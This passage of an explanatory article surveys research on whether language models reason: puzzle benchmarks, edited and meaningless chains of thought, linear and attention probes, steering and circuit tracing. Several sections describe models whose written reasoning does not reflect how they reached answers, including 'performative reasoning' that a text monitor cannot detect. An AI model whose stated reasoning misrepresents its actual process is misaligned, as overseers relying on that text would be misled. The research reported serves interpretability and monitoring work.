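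Some of Apple's other results are harder to explain as occasional slips. With a 1% error rate, a player would finish an 11-move River Crossing about 90% of the time. Claude also made its first mistake on the tower earlier with 12 disks than with ten, but a constant error rate would put that mistake at the same move on average. Shojaee and colleagues then made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, which removes chance from the output. It had solved eight disks 18.2% of the time with ordinary random sampling but now failed completely, so its mistakes did not come only from chance.

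Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This removed the need for a long answer, but success still fell sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards. They often made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

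Gemini did much better on River Crossing than Apple's results would suggest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini had little trouble with puzzles with a two-person boat, the kind that the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair across. This is always safe because everyone stays with their own agent. Repeating it takes 100 pairs across in 197 one-way crossings. With a boat for three, two complete pairs no longer fit, and the player has to plan. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

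### Newer models and unfamiliar puzzles

More recent models still failed on puzzles of this kind early in 2026. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's four. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped abruptly on harder ones, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and better performance on one type of puzzle did not carry over to others.

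Utsho and colleagues infer that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, assuming that a system with a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually. But they give the formula behind the table above, which shows that the accuracy of a system with the right algorithm and a small error rate can fall just as abruptly. The models' failure to carry skill over from one puzzle to another is better evidence for their view, although being good at Sudoku doesn't necessarily make anyone good at Rubik's Cube.

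Apple's tests did not include GPT-5.5 or any later OpenAI model. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article reports no measurements that would confirm this, and Apple's results cannot refute it.

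A 2025 study from the Santa Fe Institute, *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, looked for shortcuts behind right answers to puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers, who included Melanie Mitchell, also asked the models to state the rule in words. Some models produced as many correct grids as people, but their rules depended on superficial features more often than people's did. For example, a rule about the numbers that encode the colours might fit every grid in a puzzle that is really about which shape is on top.

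Marking only the grids would have missed this difference. But the model may not have used the stated rule to produce the grid. It may have stated a superficial rule after following a sound procedure, or the intended rule after taking a shortcut. To find out which rule the model used, a tester would need new grids on which the two rules give different answers.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games from the non-profit ARC Prize, makes it harder to rely on familiar patterns because players have to discover how each new game works by playing it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* notes that every game has been solved by at least two people without special training. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a wrong theory of the game, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but not act on it. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5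 named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This looks like a search through familiar games, although people faced with a new game make such comparisons too. These failures also come from only two models, and later ones may not share them.

### Replacing the chain of thought

Changing the written reasoning tests whether a model used the steps it wrote. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, ran such tests on small instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. Every question had two possible answers. Some questions, for example, were about whether a conclusion followed from given premises, and others about whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when three of the models wrote a chain of thought instead of answering at once.

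| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social judgement | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | +0.4 | +24.2 | −1.2 | +11.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | +11.8 | +10.2 | −0.6 | +7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | −10.4 | +3.4 | −0.4 | +7.8 |

The researchers then took 50 questions per task that a model had answered correctly and edited its chain of thought, either replacing it with three dots or introducing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The models seldom changed their answers when given only the dots, and often kept them even when given the mistaken reasoning. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer was often determined before the model wrote anything, and support this with evidence from the models' activations.

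A model is not always at fault for keeping the right answer when its chain of thought is changed. A good student who finds a misprint in a worked solution will still give the correct result. And Cox and colleagues changed the chains of thought only for questions that the models had answered correctly, which favours easy questions that need no working. On logical deduction, the larger Gemma model gained 24 percentage points from writing out its reasoning, so on at least about a quarter of those questions it was right with the chain of thought and wrong without it. Whether a model uses its written steps evidently depends on the question.

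Larger reasoning models also seem to write many steps they do not need. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open-weight reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. On standard mathematics problems, between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half of them hardly affected accuracy.

A step can be useful without passing this test. Suppose a model calculates 27 × 48 as 1,350 − 54 and then checks it as 1,080 + 216. If the tester deletes either calculation, the other still gives 1,296, so each appears to have no effect. Deleting both might change the answer. The 30% to 60% of steps with no noticeable effect may therefore include genuine checks as well as padding. The other 40% to 70% had a noticeable effect.

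### Dots and irrelevant reasoning

Text between the question and the answer can help a model even if that text is meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained a small transformer on artificial problems, such as checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in modular arithmetic. The model did much better when it wrote a row of dots before its answer than when it answered immediately.

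This is possible because a transformer computes something at every position in the text. At each dot, the attention heads can gather numbers from the list and the MLPs can work on them, so different dots can test different combinations, and the final position collects the results. But the model cannot write down a result in dots and continue from it, as it can with words and numbers. The dots therefore help with work that can run in parallel, and much less with a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. The model also needed special training to use the dots, so the study does not show that commercial models do anything similar.

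In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from correct records of a search through the maze, followed by the path. Others learned from irrelevant records, which belonged to different mazes. The irrelevant records did not make the models worse at finding paths. Models trained only on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct path.

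These experiments show that the text a model writes can help it reach an answer without describing how it got there. As Merrill told Quanta, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." The experiments do not show that the model skipped the intermediate steps. A model that tests every group of three numbers while writing only a row of dots has done the work the problem requires, even though nobody can read that work in its output. Evidence that the written reasoning is not a true account of the model's process therefore does not necessarily mean that the model isn't reasoning.

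If a model can reason without writing down its steps, it can also be tested when it writes none. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) does this by having models answer through their choice of language. A typical item tells the model to reply in Spanish if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, then gives it an unrelated task. The model has to make the comparison before it writes its first word. On 4,000 such items, covering subjects from arithmetic to social understanding, 18 models scored between 11.5% and about 75%, with GPT-4.5 scoring highest.

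In the original items, the correct language was never English, so a model that always switched languages would have scored 100%. Hagendorff and Fabi checked for this by reversing 800 items so that English was correct, and the models averaged 86.5%. They take this as evidence against simple shortcuts. But models usually reply in the language of the prompt, which was English, so a model that ignored the condition would also do well on the reversed items. A fairer measure would require the same model to get both versions of an item right.

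Hagendorff and Fabi also tested whether performance fell as the sums got harder. The model had to compare a sum with a stated result and switch languages if the two differed. The stated result was always about 20% too high or too low, so an estimate was enough. For example, a model can tell that 27 + 48 is not 90 without adding exactly. GPT-4.5 stayed accurate as the numbers grew, averaging 95.4%. GPT-4o mini also did well, at 85.8%, but they suspect that it used a shortcut. They admit that they cannot tell when a model switches from reasoning to shortcuts.

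### Approximate retrieval and new mathematics

Kambhampati has suggested that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. This would explain both sets of results. On this account, a model trained on a vast number of worked solutions produces text that resembles them. The chain of thought makes a suitable solution more likely to come next, and its literal meaning need not matter, much as muttering related words can help a person remember a name.

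This would explain why irrelevant text can be as useful as correct steps. It would also explain why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where software can check millions of attempts and training can reinforce the ones that work. On this view, Apple's puzzles showed how far a model can follow the kinds of steps it has trained on, and later training extends that limit without teaching the model the general algorithm. Kambhampati calls this a working hypothesis.

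The hypothesis that models rely on approximate retrieval makes few firm predictions. Under this hypothesis, a model fails because the problem is beyond the reach of its training, and the next model succeeds because training has extended that reach. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to say in advance which problems approximate retrieval cannot solve. A process flexible enough to select known steps and combine them correctly on new problems would also begin to meet the definition of reasoning.

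Bubeck thinks it is more productive to ask what the models can do, and his best evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a geometry problem about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Bubeck told Quanta that the model had used its own chain of thought, without a program such as Lean to check the proof. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao have also used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems.

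An open problem is a stronger test than a new version of an old one. Nobody had published a solution, so the model could not have copied it. A proof also contains steps that mathematicians can check, rather than just a numerical answer. If the proof is correct, the model has produced steps that support a new conclusion, which is hard to explain with any simple version of retrieval. Kambhampati himself told Quanta, "We are in wondrous times," and does not play down the achievement.

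A famous proof does not show that the model would reason equally well on other problems. It is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, because researchers choose which problems to try and companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. A model may combine known methods brilliantly in geometry and still make an illegal move in a long puzzle. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that he wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

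Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, and a new version of the test could also address Kambhampati's explanation. The standard Tower of Hanoi always starts with all the disks on one peg, and its solution appears in many places. A tester could instead start from a random legal position. With 20 disks, there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) of these, and a simple method solves the puzzle from any of them. If the tester asked for only the next ten moves, the model would be unlikely to slip and output limits would not matter. The model would usually succeed if it could apply the method and fail if it had learned only the standard sequence.

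## Reading a model's internal states with probes

Probes are small predictors that researchers train to read one chosen quantity from a model's activations. Researchers use them to check whether a model computed the right answer even though it gave a wrong one, and whether its answer was already determined before it wrote out its working. Both are hard to detect from the text alone.

### How to train and test a probe

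Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that adds two-digit numbers represents the carry. She takes four steps:

1. She writes a few thousand sums and labels each one 1 if its units digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise.
2. She runs the model on every sum and saves its activations at one layer and one position, such as the equals sign. Each sum gives her a list h of perhaps several thousand numbers.
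3. She sets some sums aside. On the others, she fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the formula below gives high probabilities to sums labelled 1 and low ones to the rest.
4. She applies the fitted formula, without changing it, to the sums she set aside.

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

To compute w·h, she multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two activations, their weights are 2 and −1, and the constant b is −1. Activations of (1.5, 0.5) then give w·h + b = 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, while activations of (0.5, 1.5) give −1.5 and a probability of 0.18. Researchers call this a linear probe because the formula only adds up weighted activations before turning the total into a probability. The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

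A probe must be tested on problems it wasn't trained on. With chains of thought, this requires care because activations from the same chain resemble one another, so a probe trained on some of them will do better on the rest than it would on new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions, rather than the individual activations, into five groups. For each group, it trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that group.

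That paper also shows why accuracy can mislead. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of thought into a run without one will produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this works for only 17% of activations, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. Researchers often report the AUROC (or AUC) instead, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

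### Control tasks and correlated properties

A probe can score well on new sums even if the model never computed the carry. The activations for 27 + 48 contain both numbers in some form, so a powerful enough probe could work out the carry from the 7 and the 8 by itself. This is the main reason to keep probes simple.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a further check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose the real task is to tell singular words from plural ones. For the control task, the researcher assigns each word one of two labels at random and uses that label wherever the word occurs. The language model cannot have computed these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. It may have learned the real labels in the same way. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the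 control task. Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode*, an online guide to claims about model internals, gives the example of a GPT-2 probe with 94% accuracy on singular and plural and 51% on random labels, a selectivity of 43 points.

Control tasks detect memorising, but a probe can pass them and still read the wrong property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. A probe whose score is T + 0.5N gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to those that criticise it. It therefore ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even though praise for the food adds half a point to the score.

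Klein then trained probes for service on reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes were almost equally accurate. The effect was much smaller when the two opinions were unrelated in the training reviews. The same problem affects probes for reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out that researchers often take deductive problems from one dataset and other kinds of problem from another. A probe can then tell them apart by their vocabulary and layout.

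### Logical validity in a model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, scoring 50%, but a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems had 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure it had not been trained on.

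This looks like a model that reasons correctly and then fails to report the result. Villuri and colleagues found a simpler fault. Before a model picks a word, it gives each candidate a score called a logit. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, m was above zero for every conclusion but tended to be higher for the valid ones. If valid conclusions typically scored 6 and invalid ones 4, for example, the model would answer YES to all of them, although a cut-off at 5 would separate most of them correctly. The researchers fitted such a cut-off on some logical structures and applied it to the others, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

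Most of the information was therefore available without a probe. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate the difference m, which alone ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. In the 8-billion-weight version, m reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989. The larger models were also well above chance when they had to choose between YES and NO, with the 4-billion-weight version right 92.3% of the time and the 8-billion-weight version 94.3%. Across five models and many wordings of the question, accuracy fell as the scores moved further from the cut-off.

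*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered yes to nearly every short problem about relations such as front and behind, while probes could read the right answer with an AUROC of up to 1.00. But on reworded problems with invented terms for directions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.68, compared with 0.615 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe's earlier success apparently depended a good deal on familiar words.

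It is harder to tell whether Villuri and colleagues' probe detects validity or a cue correlated with it. Several results are evidence against a superficial cue. Predicting validity from word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUROC of only 0.759, and using a separate text encoder gave 0.642. The probe's signal was weak in the model's first few layers and grew until about layer 16, as expected if the model computes it. The probe also reached about 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that used nearly the same words as the valid ones.

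However, 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions in the main test negated a valid one. Suppose the premises are "If the tests pass, the build succeeds" and "The tests pass". The valid conclusion is "The build succeeds", and the negated one is "The build does not succeed". A rule that finds the matching words in the premises and checks for a "not" would accept the first and reject the second without considering whether the tests pass. This rule would fail on some proofs but could work on many. On conclusions that named the wrong thing instead, the probe's AUROC was only 0.76 to 0.81.

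Villuri and colleagues ran a stricter test, in which the model judged a statement about where an ant ended up after moving around a grid. Each false position was the true end of some other path, so the statement alone did not show whether it was true. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on long ones. The near-perfect result on proofs therefore did not carry over to the task with the best protection against cues, though tracking an ant may be harder for these models than judging a proof.

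These results suggest that the small model does more than count shared words when it compares conclusions with premises. They don't show that it carries out the proofs, which take 8 to 16 steps. A more informative test would delete the premise "The tests pass" and keep the conclusion "The build succeeds". The conclusion would no longer follow, so the output of a validity probe should change. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) removes the "not" cue in another way. Given "if A then B", inferring B from A or not-A from not-B is valid, but inferring A from B or not-B from not-A is invalid. Valid and invalid conclusions therefore contain "not" equally often.

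A validity probe may also rely on plausibility, because valid conclusions in everyday text are usually believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that models represent validity and plausibility in similar directions, meaning similar patterns of weights over the activations. Tests of a validity probe should therefore include valid arguments with absurd conclusions.

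### Answers that are readable before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out how early in a chain of thought a model's final answer can be read. They tested two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

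At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. Forced answering made the model stop and answer immediately. A monitor (another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far and named the answer the text pointed to, if any.

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one position, predicted only 31.85% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux, little better than chance. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which first takes a weighted average of the activations at all positions so far:

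average = Σ_i a_i h_i, where a_i = e^(q·h_i) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j)

Training fits both the usual weights and q, a list that determines how much each position counts. This probe averaged 87.98% accuracy across all points in the chain of thought. The activations evidently contained the answer, but not at every token.

Boppana and colleagues' probe probably reads the answer from the model's internal states instead of working it out. The probe consists of a weighted average and a linear formula, trained on a few thousand questions, so it could hardly have learned the history and chemistry needed to answer new ones. Boppana and colleagues base the same conclusion on a control, in which they trained the same kind of probe on random labels and got 28.24%, about chance. The control cannot show this, because random labels contain no information about the answers to new questions and any probe trained on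 them would fail.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The table shows the differences between the slopes of the accuracy curves. A value near zero means that the internal signal became more accurate about as fast as the text revealed the answer.

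| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 and less so for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the harder questions was still about half as large as on the easier ones. Part of the gap may come from the monitor's instructions to give no answer when in doubt. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they cannot explain why the gap was larger on one set than the other. The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux, but that cannot explain the difference either, because forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern.

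Boppana and colleagues call it performative reasoning when a model keeps writing out steps without revealing that it is already confident of its answer. The model may do this without any pretence, by recalling the answer at once and then writing the kind of working that its training rewarded. On MMLU-Redux, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

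Some of the written reasoning did accompany a change of answer. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and it switched when the text reached the difference between the versions. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often in answers where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout as in other answers (0.020 versus 0.045 times per step). However, changes in the probe's reading did not consistently come before or after the written changes of mind.

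Smaller models seem to rely more on writing out a chain of thought to reach their answers. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, probes could barely predict the final answer at the start of the chain of thought, and their accuracy rose sharply only in the second half.

### When models compute the intermediate results

Probes can also detect intermediate results. Suppose a problem states that A = 2 + 3 and B = A + 4, and asks for B. If a probe can detect the 5 as soon as the model has read the problem, the model computed it before writing. If the 5 becomes detectable only as the model writes about A, the model computed it during the chain of thought. Researchers who probed models on symbolic arithmetic of this kind found that the models had not derived the answer when they first read the problem, but obtained the sub-answers and the answer while writing.

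This fits the results on GPQA-Diamond better than those on MMLU-Redux. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a model can recall a historical term in one step, but a calculation with several dependent steps may need more layers than a single pass provides.

Once a model has written "A = 5", a probe that recovers the value 5 from its activations may only be detecting the written text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, trains probes on activations at the end of each written step. On grade-school word problems, the probes classify the step as addition, subtraction or multiplication. The step is already in the text by then, so high accuracy would be weak evidence of how the model chose the operation. To provide stronger evidence, a probe would have to identify the operation before the model writes the step.

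A sub-answer may appear at the right moment without affecting what the model computes later. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this by replacing the activations of a written step, a method explained in the next section. In Qwen3-1.7B, the answer depended on the written step in 68.4% of two-step problems but only 29.7% of six-step ones. The larger Qwen3-4B showed no such decline. Editing the text instead of the activations made the smaller model look 9 to 19 points more dependent on its written steps.

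### Probes for confidence

Researchers can train a probe to predict whether the model's answer is right, which gives a measure of confidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from a question and a set of articles. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

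This is a modest achievement, because the probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758). The probe was better calibrated, but Foster and Hart's method could correct the stated confidence without access to the activations, by replacing each stated probability with how often past answers given that probability were right. On competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues tried a similar correction on a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 compared with 0.143).

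In other cases the probe did add information. For the same mathematics model, the probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best measure based on outputs. For Qwen3-8B without the extra training, the figures were 0.894 and 0.752.

A confidence probe may also succeed without detecting any reasoning. The 8-billion-weight forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe that only detected whether the articles offered a clear answer would predict success quite well. That could be why the probe already had an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

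The best evidence that the forecasters settle on an answer early comes from forced answering, a behavioural test. Sarfati and colleagues made the 32-billion-weight version answer without a chain of thought. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Reasoning hardly changed its stated confidence and raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. It corrected 4% of the wrong immediate answers. Forecasting may be an unfavourable test of reasoning, since a model cannot work out a missing fact about the future by thinking for longer.

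They also removed one article at a time from the smaller forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107. The written reasoning did not reflect the article's influence on the model, though the change in the forecast already showed that influence.

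### Translating activations into words

A probe measures only the quantity its designer chose. Tools that turn activations into words could give a more open-ended view. In 2026, Anthropic described one such tool, the J-lens. According to Inc. Russia, the J-lens finds a pattern of activations for each token in the vocabulary, linked to the chance that the model will produce that token now or later. A researcher can then list the words whose patterns are active, including words the model never writes.

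Anthropic also changed these patterns to see whether the model uses them. Replacing the pattern for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, currency and continent together. When Anthropic switched off this set of patterns, the model still wrote fluently and could answer multiple-choice questions, but it lost almost all of its ability to solve multi-step problems. Anthropic was studying its own models, and few outsiders could repeat these experiments on Claude.

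A tool of this kind might still miss much of the arithmetic a model does in a single pass. To reveal how a model adds 27 and 48, the tool's words would have to include something like "15" and "carry one". The words "addition" and "75" alone would give the subject and the result but not the procedure. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a 2026 paper on another such tool, makes the same distinction in its title. A model may also add by a method that English has no convenient words for, in which case an accurate translation into short phrases might not exist.

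### Information that the model does not use

An adding machine could get its sums from a stored table and also have a lamp that lights up whenever the units digits add up to ten or more. A probe could read the carry from the lamp with perfect accuracy, on new sums as well as old ones, and would pass a control task. But removing the lamp would not change any answer, because it is connected to nothing else. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) states more generally that probing gives an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use.

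To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations as it runs. *Representation Without Control* (2026) did this with a Gemma model on a task from behavioural economics. A linear probe could read the relevant condition from the activations, but steering along the probe's direction did not control the model's behaviour.

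Failed steering is not conclusive either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear formula recovered a truth label perfectly, yet weak steering with it had no consistent effect on whether the model answered truthfully. Without steering, the model gave no truthful answers in those trials, so the test could only have detected an increase, and stronger steering might have produced one. The direction that best predicts a label may also differ from the direction the model uses.

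Steering sometimes works. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, adding the plausibility direction biased the models' judgements of validity, and vice versa. The models therefore used the information that the researchers had found, though partly in judgements where it didn't belong.

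## Tracing computation through circuits and weights

Steering can show that a direction in a model's activations affects its answers. An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. The researcher works out what the answer should become if certain activations carry a particular intermediate result, then replaces those activations with the ones from a different question.

### Swapping the intermediate answer

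Consider the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas, or just because Dallas and Austin often occur together in its training text. To find out which, a researcher takes four steps:

1. She runs the model on the Dallas prompt and checks that it answers Austin.
2. She runs it on the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, and saves the activations at a layer and position where she suspects it holds the state.
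3. She runs the Dallas prompt again and overwrites the activations at that layer and position with the saved ones.
4. She lets the remaining layers finish and reads the answer.

If those activations represented Texas and the later layers use them, the answer should change to Sacramento. If the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin by another path, the answer should remain Austin.

The choice of layer matters because activations near the last layer may already hold the finished answer, Sacramento. Copying them would then change the output even if the model never represented a state. The researcher can check this by taking the activations from a prompt with a different second step, such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland is". A copied state should still give Sacramento, but a copied final answer would give Los Angeles. Activations in an early layer may hold only the city.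 She can test for that by asking about the city's mayor, since copying a state should not change that answer.

*CaKE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in a model, ran swaps of this kind on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the intermediate entity changed the final answer to match the new entity in more than 80% of cases. Replacing the relation (the "capital of" part) worked less well. On these questions, the models usually computed the intermediate answer and used it.

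Some researchers use random noise instead of a second question. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) adds noise to the subject of the question, copies one activation from the noisy run into a normal run, and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is 0.6. A large effect shows that the answer depends on the activation, but it does not show what the activation represents, because noise does not point to any particular wrong answer.

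*Hopping Too Late* (2024) traced the order of the steps models take to answer questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Early layers encoded John Lennon in the activations at the song title. The information then moved to the end of the question, where later layers retrieved Yoko Ono. This order can explain some failures. Each layer runs only once per token, so a model that identifies Lennon too late cannot use facts stored in earlier layers. Copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one sometimes corrected a wrong answer.

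Models can also learn longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained small models on questions with up to four steps, then changed one intermediate entity at a time while keeping the others fixed. The models looked up the entities one after another in successive layers, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps.

Training does not always produce such a chain. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) points out that training on final answers rewards a memorised answer as much as one reached in two steps. The researchers added a training signal that pushed the activations towards the intermediate entity, but their models still could not combine the facts without a chain of thought.

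### How circuit tracing works

An interchange intervention tests a guess about what the activations hold, so researchers must first make one. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, helps them find good guesses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

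Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using a large stock of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If x_l is the list of activations that enters layer l, then

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} a_k

Here a_l lists the strengths of the features at layer l, and ŷ_l is the imitation of the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, with a penalty for using many features. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is active, so they call one that responds to text about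 Texas a "Texas" feature.

For a given prompt, a feature's influence on a later feature is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "say Austin" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 4. A "Texas" feature of strength 4 with a weight of 0.5 supplies 2, and a "say a capital" feature of strength 3 with a weight of 1 supplies 3. The total of 5 activates the "say Austin" feature, which neither input would do alone.

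The full graph of these influences can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones. They also sort the features by hand into groups with related meanings. Since the graph describes the imitation rather than Haiku itself, they then suppress or strengthen the features in Haiku and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

### Geography, addition and an invented cosine

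The graph for the Dallas prompt showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered Sacramento.

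The graph also had connections that ran directly from Dallas to Austin. Haiku therefore used both the intermediate step and a direct association, so its answer to even this one prompt was neither purely reasoning nor purely recall. The swap was also more complicated than the four-step procedure above suggests. The researchers pushed the Texas features below zero and chose how strongly to activate the replacements, and replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Results from exaggerated activations are weaker evidence of what the model does with normal ones.

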